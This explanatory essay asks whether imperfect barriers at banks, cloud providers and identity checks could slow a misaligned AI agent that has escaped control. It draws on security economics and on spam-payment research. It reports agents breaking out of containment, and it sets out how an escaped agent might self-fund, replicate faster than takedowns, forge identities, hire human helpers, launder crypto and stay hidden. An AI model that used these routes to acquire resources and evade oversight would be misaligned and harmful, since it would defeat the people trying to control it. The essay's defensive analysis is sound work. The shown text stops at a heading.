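# Whether imperfect barriers to money, compute and identity can slow a misaligned AI agent

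## What an AI agent must obtain from others, and what friction does to it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task over many steps by opening web pages, writing and running code, and using outside services, often with little human direction. A misaligned agent does this in pursuit of ends that neither its developer nor its operator intended. People have lost control of such a system when they can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop it. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI used "loss of control" in this practical sense in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

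An agent beyond human control would still run on processors that somebody owns and electricity that somebody pays for. It would need compute (processors and time to run a model on them), money, accounts and login credentials. Obtaining these is called resource acquisition. Companies sell most of them. A bank, a cloud provider or an identity check is a chokepoint when many routes to a resource pass through it. The company or person who runs the chokepoint, called the intermediary, can refuse, suspend or report a customer.

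Friction means anything that makes an action more expensive, slower or easier to notice without making it impossible. One check can do all three. Suppose a cloud company runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the kind of identity check banks use when someone opens an account, and asks for a passport scan and a short video call. An agent could buy a forged scan and hire somebody to appear on the call. It would then have spent money, waited for the appointment, and left the company with a face, a document number and a payment record. Other measures have only some of these effects. A surcharge raises the price for every customer, so it doesn't make the agent easier to notice. A log of who rents which machines can expose the agent, but it adds no expense or delay until someone reads it.

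A preventive barrier is one the agent cannot pass, however much it spends or however long it waits. A developer aims for prevention when it keeps a model on machines with no route to the internet. Such a barrier has failed if the agent gets through it once. Friction, by contrast, applies again to each additional account, machine and month, so it can be more or less effective.

Detectability depends on people more than cost and delay do. Detection time runs from the agent's first unauthorised act until someone notices it, and response time runs from then until someone stops the agent. Warning time is the time left after detection before nobody can stop the agent at acceptable cost. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI laboratories quickly locked systems down after the incidents of summer 2026, but that the ability to detect a loss of control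 has not kept pace with what the models can do. On that view, a barrier that an agent passes unnoticed adds only some cost and delay.

### Breaking out and full escape

How much an agent has to buy depends on where its model runs. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts rogue behaviour into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In October 2026, Sourbut judged that the first two had already happened and that full escape and infiltration remained hypothetical.

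An AI agent breaks in when it gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery, as human criminals do every day. It breaks out when it gets beyond the test environment or the permissions meant to contain it. It can do both while its model still runs on its developer's machines, and the developer can then stop it by switching those machines off, provided that someone there notices. The OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*) were in this position. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that they earned nothing, bought no compute, and ran only on machines that somebody else paid for.

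A fully escaped agent would run somewhere its developer cannot reach. It would no longer have free compute, so friction at banks and cloud companies, which hardly affects an agent on its developer's hardware, would start to matter.

### What an escaped agent needs, and who sells it

Compute comes mostly from cloud companies, which rent out servers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), an early proposal for identity checks on their customers, defines a compute provider as any entity that provides access to computing power and infrastructure. This definition could include hardware sellers and large firms that use their own machines. That breadth is useful because an agent that a large cloud company turns away might rent from a small one, or buy processors through a human helper. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats cloud companies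 as intermediaries in AI regulation and examines what they could feasibly do: secure their systems, keep records, verify identities, classify workloads and account for the compute that customers use. Both proposals were aimed at developers of the most advanced models, and the 2023 scheme included a threshold of computing power that an agent renting a handful of servers to stay running might well not reach.

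The agent also needs access to a model. It can hold a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or it can pay a model developer or reseller for each request. If it has the weights, it can run the model itself and depends on whoever rents out the processors. An agent that pays for each request amounts to a set of instructions and stored notes that sends every decision to a vendor's model, and the vendor can watch the requests and cut them off. An agent that failed to take its own weights could fall back on a model that anyone may download, though often a weaker one.

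Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges supply the means of payment. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on AI systems that could pay for their own operation, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that an agent has great difficulty using ordinary banks because it has no identity as a natural person. A cryptographic wallet avoids this problem, because whoever holds the keys controls the funds, and no administrator can disable the wallet at the protocol level. Some sellers of model access, such as OpenRouter, already take cryptocurrency, and payment schemes such as x402 and Google's AP2 let software start a payment by itself. A wallet still leaves chokepoints, because the agent must find a seller who accepts its coins without further checks.

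An agent also needs accounts with freelance marketplaces, where it might earn money, and with email, telephone and social media companies, which users may need to sign up for other services. Qu and colleagues list the obstacles that platforms put in the way of automated users, including identity verification, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), QR-code logins and outright bans on automation.

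Many of these accounts require a usable identity, and nobody lawfully sells one to software. The agent would have to forge, steal or borrow one, or hire a person to lend theirs; platforms on which agents can hire people for physical tasks already exist. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes to remove this difficulty by giving agents digital identities independent of any human operator, their own wallets, and reputations recorded on a public ledger so that trust needs no central intermediary. Such a system would help honest agents trade, but it would also remove an obstacle that misaligned agents now face.

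### When an agent can pay its own way

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for a system that could obtain all this for itself, and they describe four levels of progress toward one.

A Level 1 agent uses tools and carries out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, compute and means of payment, and can stop it by closing the process or revoking its credentials. A Level 2 agent holds its own money and earns enough to cover its costs. It still depends on one host or one identity-checked account, so the host can shut it down however much money it has. A Level 3 agent avoids this by renting new machines, moving its keys, policies and memory to them, and continuing to run without human help. Any single copy can then be lost without ending the lineage. A Level 4 agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code, tests the changes, and shifts tactics when platforms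 act against it.

The paper covers only agents that pursue goals set by a developer and do not rewrite them. A misaligned agent would have different goals and a different starting position. It would probably lose its sponsor before it had any income, and would have to manage Levels 2 and 3 quickly. The paper's arithmetic still applies, because a server costs the same whatever the customer wants it for.

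Level 2 begins where expected revenue at least covers running costs:

$$E[R] \ge C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{retry}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{tx}}$$

On the left, $E[R]$ is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The terms on the right are costs: $C_{\text{cloud}}$ for rented computers and storage, $C_{\text{inf}}$ for inference (running the model), $C_{\text{retry}}$ for work wasted on failures and repeated attempts, $C_{\text{tool}}$ for outside tools and model services, and $C_{\text{tx}}$ for cryptocurrency transaction fees. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking income may find that illicit work pays better. An agent can also lower $C_{\text{cloud}}$ by stealing computing time.

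The paper cites one agent whose builder reported that it published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week. It also cites a running cost of roughly one dollar an hour, or 168 dollars a week, from the maker of MiniMax-M2.5, a language model. An agent with those earnings and costs would make about 32 dollars a week, and buying a single replacement account for 40 dollars would turn that into a loss. The figures come from different systems, and each is a maker's own claim, so the calculation only illustrates the inequality. Versions of the paper differ on how close agents are to breaking even. The 16 March version interprets the available benchmarks as showing that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks. In the 13 April version, Qu and colleagues instead stress that a leading agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index.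 That result dates from 2025 and is a weak guide to agents at the end of 2026.

The inequality omits entry cost, which is what an agent spends to obtain one working account or machine. A natural fix is to divide entry cost by account life, the time until somebody suspends the account or shuts the machine down, and add the result to the running costs. A 30-dollar account that lasts 30 days adds one dollar a day, but if the platform suspends it after three days, it adds ten dollars a day. A platform can therefore impose the same burden by making accounts ten times as expensive or by closing the agent's accounts ten times sooner, but closing them sooner does not raise the price for honest customers.

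Level 3 has a condition of its own. New copies must start faster than takedowns (the shutting down of accounts, machines or running copies) remove the old ones:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Copies cost money, so an agent that only breaks even can survive but cannot multiply. Any friction that reduces its surplus therefore also slows its replication.

Qu and colleagues present the second condition as a threshold, but friction can make a lineage more likely to die out even if it doesn't reverse the inequality. If $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$ are rates per running copy, and copies start and stop independently, standard probability theory implies that a lineage with $n$ copies that meets the condition still dies out with probability $(\lambda_{\text{takedown}}/\lambda_{\text{spawn}})^n$. When takedowns run at half the rate of new starts,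 a lineage with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out; at four fifths of the rate, the chance is 80%. With ten copies, the chances are about 0.1% and 11%. Friction that falls short of the threshold is therefore most effective early, when there are few copies. Independence is a strong assumption, because copies that share a wallet or a forged identity may all be shut down together.

Each kind of friction enters these conditions at a different place.

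| What the intermediary does | Effect on the agent | Term that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company adds a surcharge for unverified customers | Cost | $C_{\text{cloud}}$ rises |
| Model vendor raises its prices | Cost | $C_{\text{inf}}$ or $C_{\text{tool}}$ rises; neither does if the agent runs its own weights |
| Payment service charges more for cryptocurrency transfers | Cost | $C_{\text{tx}}$ rises |
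| Website sets CAPTCHAs or blocks automated logins | Cost, some delay | $C_{\text{retry}}$ rises |
| Freelance marketplace checks identity before it pays out | Cost, delay, detectability | $E[R]$ falls or arrives later; entry cost rises |
| Cloud company makes new customers wait for machines | Delay | $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ falls |
| Cloud company flags unusual patterns of rental and acts on them | Detectability | $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$ rises; account life falls |

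Outright prevention would set $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ to zero on every route. Neither condition includes a term for responses to a warning other than taking copies down, such as alerting other companies or fixing the security hole the agent came through.

### The question in dispute

Security economists hold that a barrier helps against human attackers even when they can pass it, because passing it costs them money, takes time and leaves traces. But a capable misaligned agent may be patient, may run many copies at once and has no fear of punishment. Whether imperfect barriers would slow it depends on how large the friction is relative to the agent's surplus and its rate of copying, and nobody has measured either of these for a fully escaped agent.

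Defenders of friction expect the reasoning about human attackers to apply to AI agents too. Sceptics think agents can overcome such barriers by being patient and running copies of themselves in parallel. Qu and colleagues are closer to the sceptics, arguing that central control changes how common these agents are but not whether they exist. Others would drop uniform barriers and make access easy for agents that a person or company is accountable for, and difficult for the rest.

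The disagreement is over four questions: whether higher prices stop an agent whose labour is cheap, whether many simultaneous attempts get the agent past a barrier or expose it, whether delay gives people enough time to notice and respond, and how often an agent that meets a barrier will switch to a route without one. Criminologists call this switch displacement.

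## The case that barriers which can be passed still help

Most internet users ignore most of the security advice they receive, yet most come to no regular harm. This suggests that a defence can help without blocking every possible attack. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley explains this through the economics of attacks. When he wrote, about two billion people were online, far more than the number of criminals, and a criminal who wants money has to make a profit on average. Many attacks that work technically lose money, so nobody keeps using them. Proponents of imperfect barriers expect something similar to hold for a misaligned agent that has to pay for its own servers.

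### When an attack stops paying

Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief* (2003), worked out the algebra. Their thief has found an unknown flaw in a widely used program and robs one organisation after another through it. A successful theft brings in loot worth $\ell$, and an attempt fails with probability $P_f$. With probability $P_c$ the police catch and convict the thief, at a cost to the thief of $F$ in fines or their equivalent. Each theft also has a probability $P_d$ of revealing the flaw, after which the program's maker repairs it and the spree is over. The thief therefore expects to make $(1-P_f)\ell - P_cF$ from each theft, and gets to attempt $1 + (1-P_d) + (1-P_d)^2 + \dots = 1/P_d$ thefts on average. Multiplying the two gives the value of the flaw:

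$$E = \frac{(1-P_f)\,\ell - P_c F}{P_d}$$

If finding a flaw costs more than $E$, a thief who wants a profit won't look for one.

Suppose a successful theft yields 1,000 dollars, half of all attempts fail, and the police never catch anyone. If one attempt in ten reveals the flaw the thief is exploiting, the flaw is worth an expected 5,000 dollars to the thief. If better monitoring raises that rate to one in five, the flaw is worth only 2,500 dollars, even though no single theft has become harder.

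A misaligned AI agent may not fear prison or fines, but the formula still applies. Without that fear, $P_cF$ drops out and $P_d$ remains. When a company works out how an agent got its accounts, the agent loses that method and has to pay for another. The method might have been a template for forged passports or a person willing to appear on video calls.

A thief can also rob everyone at once, before anyone has time to repair the flaw. Here Schechter and Smith drop $P_d$ and assume that exposure at any one target costs the thief the loot from all of them. If each of $n$ equal targets adds a risk $r$ of exposure, the expected take is $n\ell(1-nr)$, which peaks near $n = 1/(2r)$. With a 1% risk per target, the thief does best by robbing about 50 targets and expects to keep the equivalent of the loot from 25. With a 2% risk, the best number is about 25, and the thief expects to keep the equivalent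 of 12.5. The result depends heavily on the assumption that exposure at one target loses all the loot, which would be false of copies of an agent that share no wallet or identity.

Schechter and Smith also distinguish terrorists from thieves, because terrorists gain from doing damage even if they steal nothing. A misaligned agent could resemble terrorists in this respect, since it wants compute or money for some further purpose and might accept a loss on one step to achieve it. But it still has a budget. If it spends 300 dollars on an account and earns 200 with it, it has 100 dollars less for next week's servers. The economic argument is weakest against an agent that begins with a large stolen sum, since it could run at a loss for a long time.

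Herley's simpler version of the rule is that the average gain from an attack must exceed its cost, counting failed attempts and every expense incurred before the attacker has money to spend. This rule constrains attackers only if attacks cost something. Herley argues that they do, because otherwise spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic, and he calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort".

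Much of that cost comes after the break-in. A thief can use a stolen bank password to transfer money, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, people who accept the reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route such as Western Union. A mule can be used only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. Herley thinks the supply of mules is the real limit on the business, and that this explains why stolen credentials reportedly sell for less than a penny per dollar in the account.

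Herley also observes that criminals reach millions of people only with attacks whose total cost barely rises as the number of victims grows. An expense that recurs for each victim makes the total rise with every new target, so he suggests looking for more places to impose one, such as an old proposal to charge a small sum for every email. The entry cost of an account is an expense of this kind. Some of his examples are out of date, because he considered scams that require research on the victim or a long correspondence too laborious to carry out on a large scale, and a language model can now do both cheaply. Language models don't reduce a deposit or a mule's commission in the same way, because the agent pays it to somebody else.

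Attackers waste money on bad targets too. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker must succeed once in every 20 attempts to break even, the attacker needs to find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among good targets than among the rest. Herley proposes making this harder by creating fake bank accounts. Defenders could try the same on an AI agent by advertising cloud servers that anyone can rent without answering any questions, and watching who rents them.

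A defence can work this way even if it blocks no one. Schneier (2005), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Security Countermeasures*, discusses a newspaper column about LoJack, a 695-dollar radio transmitter that car owners hide in their vehicles and that summons the police after a theft. LoJack doesn't make a car harder to drive away, but no sticker shows which cars have it, so stealing any car becomes riskier. A visible alarm, by contrast, may only send the thief to another car, an effect called displacement.

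How much a careless company matters depends on what the agent is trying to do. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) compares defences to those of a medieval city. If each family guards its own stretch of wall, the laziest family decides the outcome of a siege, but in a war of attrition everyone's efforts add up. An agent that needs one server for one night only has to find one careless company. An agent that needs new accounts and machines every week for a year is closer to fighting a war of attrition, since every refusal and suspension sets it back even if another company eventually lets it in. People who defend imperfect barriers mostly have this second kind of agent in mind.

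### Buying time

A barrier that an agent will eventually pass can still hold it up while people react. Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, turned this into a rule in *Time Based Security* (1999). Protection is good enough if

$$P > D + R$$

where $P$ is the time for which the barrier holds out, $D$ is detection time and $R$ is response time. Buyers of safes already think like this, because testers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand tools. A safe that lasts 30 minutes is adequate if the alarm sounds after five and guards arrive within another 20.

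Engineers who protect nuclear sites use a stricter version, in which only the delay after the first alarm counts. If an intruder spends an hour cutting through a fence and the first sensor is on the far side, the guards gain nothing from that hour. Suppose an agent sets off an alarm with five days of steps still ahead of it, such as waiting for a payout and then for a new cloud account to clear. If people need three days to respond, they stop it with two days to spare. If the alarm comes at the last step, when the agent is copying itself onto machines that nobody can reach, the same three-day response is too late, even if the agent took months to get there.

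The order of the barriers therefore matters. If a cloud company makes new customers wait a week for their machines, it gains more by checking their identities before the wait than after it.

Weak alarms also add up. Suppose an agent has to get past five checks, and each has an independent 20% chance of raising an alarm. The agent passes all five in silence with probability $0.8^5$, about 33%, so the chance of at least one alarm is

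$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

Some of those alarms would come too late. Suppose the agent has eight days of work left after the first check, and five, four, two and zero days left after the next four. The chance that an alarm comes in time then depends on how fast people respond.

| Response time | Checks that leave enough time | Chance of an alarm in time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 1 | 20% |
| 3 days | 3 | 49% |
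| 1 day | 4 | 59% |

Cutting the response time from six days to three more than doubles the chance of stopping the agent, even with the same checks. The fifth check never helps, no matter how fast the response is.

These figures assume that the checks are independent, and real ones often aren't. If all five companies buy their identity checks from the same vendor, a forged passport that passes one check will pass the others, so the chance of any alarm is only 20%. In a middle case, half of all agents carry forgeries that no check ever flags, and the other half face a 40% chance of an alarm at each check. The average per check is still 20%, but the chance of at least one alarm across all five is about 46%, lower than if the checks were independent.

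Dependence can also help the defenders. If the checks look for different mistakes, so that avoiding one alarm makes another more likely, the total can rise above 67%. Schechter and Smith similarly argue that a thief who attacks many targets faces very little added risk after the first if the defences are identical, but more danger with each attack if the defences differ and victims share what they have learned. A warning from the first company could therefore raise an agent's chance of being caught at the second well above 20%.

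Alarms also go off for honest customers. If each of the five checks wrongly flags 1% of them, about 5% of honest customers trigger at least one alarm. With ten agents among a million customers, the checks would flag about seven agents and 49,000 people. Somebody has to sort through that list before any response can start, and each day of sorting uses up a day of the delay that the barriers created. Under Schwartau's rule, checks with few false alarms are therefore better, even if they miss some agents.

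### The banks behind spam

*Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced the whole criminal business behind spam to look for its weak point. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, some of it from spam-sending programs that they ran in a controlled environment. They crawled the advertised sites, grouped them by the business behind them, and placed over 100 orders for medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. They then identified the companies that each business relied on, including the registrar that sold its web address, the bank that accepted the card payment and the supplier that shipped the pills.

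Levchenko and colleagues obtained payment details for 76 purchases from businesses advertised by spam, and found that only 13 banks had handled them. Three of those banks served the businesses that accounted for over 95% of the spam. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) placed the three in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis. The 95% is a share of advertising, so it shows only roughly where the money went.

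The banks stood out because they were hard to replace as well as concentrated. Web addresses were concentrated too, with one Russian registrar having sold almost 40% of those advertised, but a spammer who lost an address could buy another for under a dollar. A new server could be rented for as little as 30 dollars a month. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to take cards, involved setup fees and several days of vetting by a bank, a card network and a payment processor, and few banks would knowingly take such customers. Levchenko and colleagues judge an intervention by the cost of replacing what the business lost plus the sales it misses in the meantime, and they expected closing merchant accounts to hurt most on both counts.

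The payment records already gave the banks the information they needed to refuse these merchants. About 85% of the pharmacy purchases carried the card networks' correct code for drug stores, probably because Visa fined banks heavily for disguising risky sales.

Levchenko and colleagues' ranking of interventions was a forecast, because they did not close any accounts themselves. They suggested that card networks refuse to settle payments to banks known to serve spammers. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* notes that similar restrictions already applied to some online gambling. Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

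McCoy and colleagues tested the forecast in a follow-up, *Priceless* (2012). For two years they bought from online pharmacies and counterfeit-software shops while brand owners and card networks worked to close those shops' merchant accounts. Persistent complaints seriously hurt the shops, especially the software sellers, some of whom stopped trading. Other merchants found new banks and began screening out buyers who looked like investigators. Nobody assigned the closures at random, so other causes could explain part of the decline. Still, businesses that had survived years of spam filters and website takedowns lost income after brand owners and card networks targeted their merchant accounts.

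A crackdown on fake Twitter accounts wore off faster. Lecture slides posted by ICIR, an internet research centre in Berkeley, describe how researchers bought about 120,000 such accounts from 27 sellers. The researchers learned to recognise accounts registered from the same template, and gave Twitter a way to find millions more. Immediately after Twitter acted, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later the figure was 50%. Sellers had not changed their prices, so each working account effectively cost ten times the listed price just after the crackdown, and twice the listed price two weeks later.

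The contrast fits the forecast in *Click Trajectories*. A seller of fake accounts can write a new registration template in days, while a shop that loses its bank has to persuade another bank to accept it. If the same is true of AI agents, companies would benefit more from making slow-to-replace resources harder to obtain than from blocking disposable accounts.

### Extending the argument to AI agents

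Qu and colleagues apply the economic argument to AI. They recommend "economic frictions for fully automated participation" in online services, monitoring for unusual patterns of automated purchasing, and checks that distinguish people from programs. They offer these as examples and don't estimate how large the friction would have to be. They also hold that central control affects only how common self-funding agents become. This only partly counts against friction, because its defenders mainly want to make such agents rarer and shorter-lived.

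Cryptocurrency makes it harder to apply the spam result to AI agents. The spammers needed ordinary shoppers to pay by card, and an agent may not. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes banks as a chokepoint where institutions can monitor payments, halt them and freeze accounts. It explains that blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments, exist partly to remove that control. No administrator can reverse a blockchain payment, so a thief who receives one doesn't need a mule. The need for a mule is what makes stolen bank passwords so hard to turn into cash.

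Marino and Juels point out that some control remains at exchanges, cash machines and other places where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods, and at custodial wallets, in which a company holds the keys for its customers. Regulators already require many of these businesses to check identities and stop suspicious transactions. An agent could avoid these controls by using an exchange with lax checks, paying in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar), or passing its money through a mixer that hides its origin.

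Anyone can also read the amount and the two addresses in each payment on the ledger, details that a bank would keep private. Marino and Juels want firms that track fraud on blockchains to extend their systems to detect rogue AI. On their account, cryptocurrency weakens the power to refuse a payment much more than the power to notice one. Noticing helps only if someone, such as an exchange or a cloud company, later refuses the agent.

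For compute, the idea goes back to 2023, when Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme in which the US government would require providers to verify large customers, keep records and report high-risk ones. They also pointed out that the scheme has an advantage over export controls on chips, because a provider can suspend a customer at any time, whereas a government can't easily recall a chip after allowing its export.

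The records an identity check creates might be more useful against a misaligned agent than the check itself. Suppose an agent uses a forged passport to open accounts at ten cloud companies. If one company discovers the forgery and shares the document number and payment details, the other nine can search their own records for them. A single detection then threatens everything the agent has rented under that identity, the same condition that limited Schechter and Smith's mass thief. To avoid this, the agent would need a separate identity for each account, so its entry cost would rise with each one.

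Cloud companies have little reason to build this unprompted. Anderson and Moore observe that security tends to fail when the party guarding a system doesn't suffer from its failure. In their example of card fraud, American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a payment, while British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and the customer was mistaken. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security. A cloud company that rents servers to a misaligned agent collects the rent, while other people suffer most of the harm.

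Governments have been slow to change that. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty in January 2025, and by mid-2025 the department had not finalized the identity checks either. The full checks would have applied only to foreign customers, so an agent with a convincing American identity could have avoided them.

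## The case that friction fails against patient AI agents running in parallel

The thieves and spammers in the economic argument were people who got tired, worked on a few things at a time, needed income soon and could go to prison. Sceptics of friction think a capable misaligned agent would differ from them in all these ways, so barriers that discouraged human criminals would do little to stop it. Their view rests on six premises, and some could be true while others are false. For example, an agent might do tedious work with little effort but still be unable to wait.

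| Premise | Effect of friction it undermines | What would show whether it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Tedious work costs an AI agent little | Cost | The price of running a model through sign-ups, checks and failed attempts |
| Many copies can try at once | Delay | How many copies an agent can pay for, and how often they raise alarms |
| One copy can pass a working method to all the others | Cost | How many accounts a method yields before a company closes it off |
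| An agent can wait | Delay | What an idle agent pays to survive, and what changes in the meantime |
| An agent does not fear prison | Detectability, as a threat | Whether agents avoid acts that could lose them accounts, money or copies |
| One open route is enough | All three | Whether such routes exist, and how much an agent can obtain through one |

All six premises are at least partly empirical. The one about prison comes closest to being true by definition, because nobody can lock up a program, but how an agent responds to other losses is an empirical question.

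### Cheap labour, many copies and shared methods

Much everyday friction works because it is tedious. A long form, a CAPTCHA on every page or a support desk that answers only after three emails can use up a human attacker's afternoon, and some attackers give up. A language model can do the same work for the price of the processing time.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic report what comparable drudgery costs in software security. They had Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost under 20,000 dollars in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. In another test, the model had to get around a Linux protection that stops attackers from reading the most useful parts of memory.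 It worked out an attack that read only the unprotected parts, and gained full control of the machine in under a day for less than 2,000 dollars.

These results support the premise about cheap labour, but they come from an easier setting than a bank or a cloud company. The OpenBSD search ran in isolated test environments where no defender was watching, so a failed run wasted only processing time. A bank can record a failed application and refuse the next one. Cheap labour also doesn't reduce deposits and other fees.

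Defenders can use cheap AI labour too. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition, and advise security teams to have models sort alerts and summarise events. If a model could review thousands of wrongly flagged customers overnight, a cloud company would spend less of its response time sorting alerts.

Running many copies of an agent at once mainly reduces delay. Someone who applies to 50 cloud companies one after another, at two days each, needs 100 days, while 50 copies applying at the same time could finish in two. But if every company makes new customers wait a week, each copy still has to wait a week. The copies also need processors to run on, which are what the agent is trying to obtain, and each application gives another company a chance to notice something suspicious.

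Copies of one model may also make the same choices. When Carlini and colleagues ran many copies in parallel, they gave each one a different file to examine, partly so that the copies wouldn't find the same flaw hundreds of times. An agent would have to organise its copies in a similar way, or it might send nearly identical forgeries to 50 companies.

In the lineages that Qu and colleagues describe, each new copy inherits the agent's memory, so a method that one copy discovers can serve all of them, and the agent pays for the discovery once. Suppose it costs $D$ to find a way past a company's checks and $a$ to use it each time, for instance to buy a forged document. If the method yields $n$ accounts before the company closes it off, the entry cost of each account is

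$$c = \frac{D}{n} + a$$

If the method costs 3,000 dollars to discover ($D$) and 10 dollars per use ($a$), each of 1,000 accounts costs 13 dollars. If the company doubles the discovery cost, that rises to only 16 dollars, whereas doubling the cost per use raises it to 23 dollars. The sceptics are therefore right that a puzzle an agent has to solve only once loses most of its value against a large group of copies.

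But the company also influences $n$. If it recognises the method after 100 accounts instead of 1,000, each account costs 40 dollars instead of 13. Copies that share a method tend to leave similar traces, like the fake Twitter accounts that sellers registered from one template, which makes the method easier to recognise early.

### An agent that can wait

Human criminals have bills to pay, and a week's delay may be enough to make them try something else. An agent could save its weights and notes in cheap storage and leave a small program running to restart it months later. It could also open one account a month instead of 50 in a day, which would look more like ordinary customer behaviour.

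Delay can make an intruder give up, and it can give defenders time to detect and stop the intruder. An AI agent's patience removes only the first benefit. Schwartau's rule, that a barrier must hold for longer than detection and response take, doesn't depend on the intruder's patience. A sceptic who concludes that delay is useless must also believe that nobody will notice the agent during the wait, or that nobody will act.

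Waiting also has disadvantages for the agent. Companies fix security flaws, close dormant accounts and change their forms. AI developers with far more compute train better models, some of which defenders could use to look for the agent. An agent whose only goal is to keep existing could put up with falling behind. One whose goal is influence over the world would have to keep improving with a small fraction of the processors its competitors have, while hiding from them.

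### Deterrence without prison

Barriers that leave traces also work as a threat, because someone who expects to be caught may not try. The economic theory of this comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, which reprints Becker's article of 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Let $Y$ be what they gain from the offence, $p$ the probability of conviction, $f$ the punishment expressed in money, and $U$ the value they place on an outcome. The expected value of the offence is then

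$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

Raising either the probability of being caught, $p$, or the fine, $f$, reduces the offender's expected utility. For someone indifferent to risk, this simplifies to $Y - pf$, where $Y$ is the gain from the offense, so only the product of $p$ and $f$ matters. A 10% chance of a 10,000-dollar fine deters this person as much as a 1% chance of a 100,000-dollar fine. Police and courts are expensive, while a fine costs society almost nothing beyond collecting it. The cheapest policy would therefore be to catch very few offenders and punish them harshly. Becker notes that English-speaking countries tended toward this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

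People with experience of the courts have generally thought that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Becker cites two supporting studies from the 1960s, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, which both used data from American states on seven serious crimes. Crime was lower where conviction was more likely and where punishment was heavier, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. In Becker's model, this means offenders like risk. A small chance of a severe punishment deters them less than a large chance of a mild one because it is a bigger gamble.

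These estimates are old, and such comparisons can't easily separate cause from effect. A state with a lot of crime may convict a smaller share of offenders because its police are overworked.

For an AI agent, the penalty $f$ doesn't include prison, shame or a criminal record. If $f$ included nothing else, the probability of detection $p$ wouldn't matter, and an agent certain of being caught would behave like one certain to escape. But an agent that is caught may still lose its account, the money in it and the copies that depend on it. It can act to avoid these losses without feeling fear, as long as it plans ahead and has a use for what it would lose.

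Suppose a fraudulent job on a freelance marketplace brings in $100. If the marketplace catches the agent, the agent keeps the money but loses a $300 balance and an account that costs $40 to replace. An agent that is indifferent to risk and has no better option takes the job whenever the chance of detection is below 100/340, or about 29%. A person in the same position who also faces a criminal sentence equivalent to losing $10,000 takes it only if the chance is below about 1%. The marketplace would have to catch the agent about 30 times as often to deter it equally well.

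The agent can weaken the threat further by emptying its account every day, so that it risks losing only the 40-dollar account. The job would then be profitable even if detection were certain. A marketplace can prevent this by holding payments for two weeks, so that the account always contains money the agent could lose. Delayed payment can partly replace the punishment that would deter a person.

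Qu and colleagues consider legal ways to give an AI agent more to lose. A court could freeze or seize an agent's funds, and a limited form of legal personality would let courts fine the agent and require it to carry insurance or post a bond. These measures work only on agents that keep their money where an intermediary can reach it, and a misaligned agent has a strong reason to keep its money elsewhere.

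Without prison, governments lose Becker's cheap option of punishing a few offenders very severely. An agent can lose only what it has exposed, so if the sceptics are right about punishment, defenders have to rely more on catching it often.

Taking down a copy also works without deterring the agent. Becker points out that prison reduces crime partly because prisoners can't commit offences outside, whether or not the sentence deters anyone. A takedown likewise stops a copy even if the agent is indifferent to losing it. Unlike a prisoner, though, the agent may have other copies running elsewhere, and one of them can start a replacement.

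The people an agent depends on can still be punished. Someone who lends their passport, appears on a video call or collects a parcel of processors for the agent can go to prison, and so can the manager of a hosting company who knowingly rents to it. Becker's full formula applies to these people, but the threat of punishment deters them less if the agent has tricked them into thinking they work for an ordinary employer.

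Legal deterrence is also weaker against people who release an agent on purpose. Qu and colleagues argue that legal liability requires an identifiable owner who remains accountable, but a self-funding agent can keep running after its owner loses control or interest. They add that people acting from ideology, malice or a wish to experiment may not care about the legal risk. In their view, regulation reduces the number of compliant deployments and leaves some anonymous ones.

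### One open route

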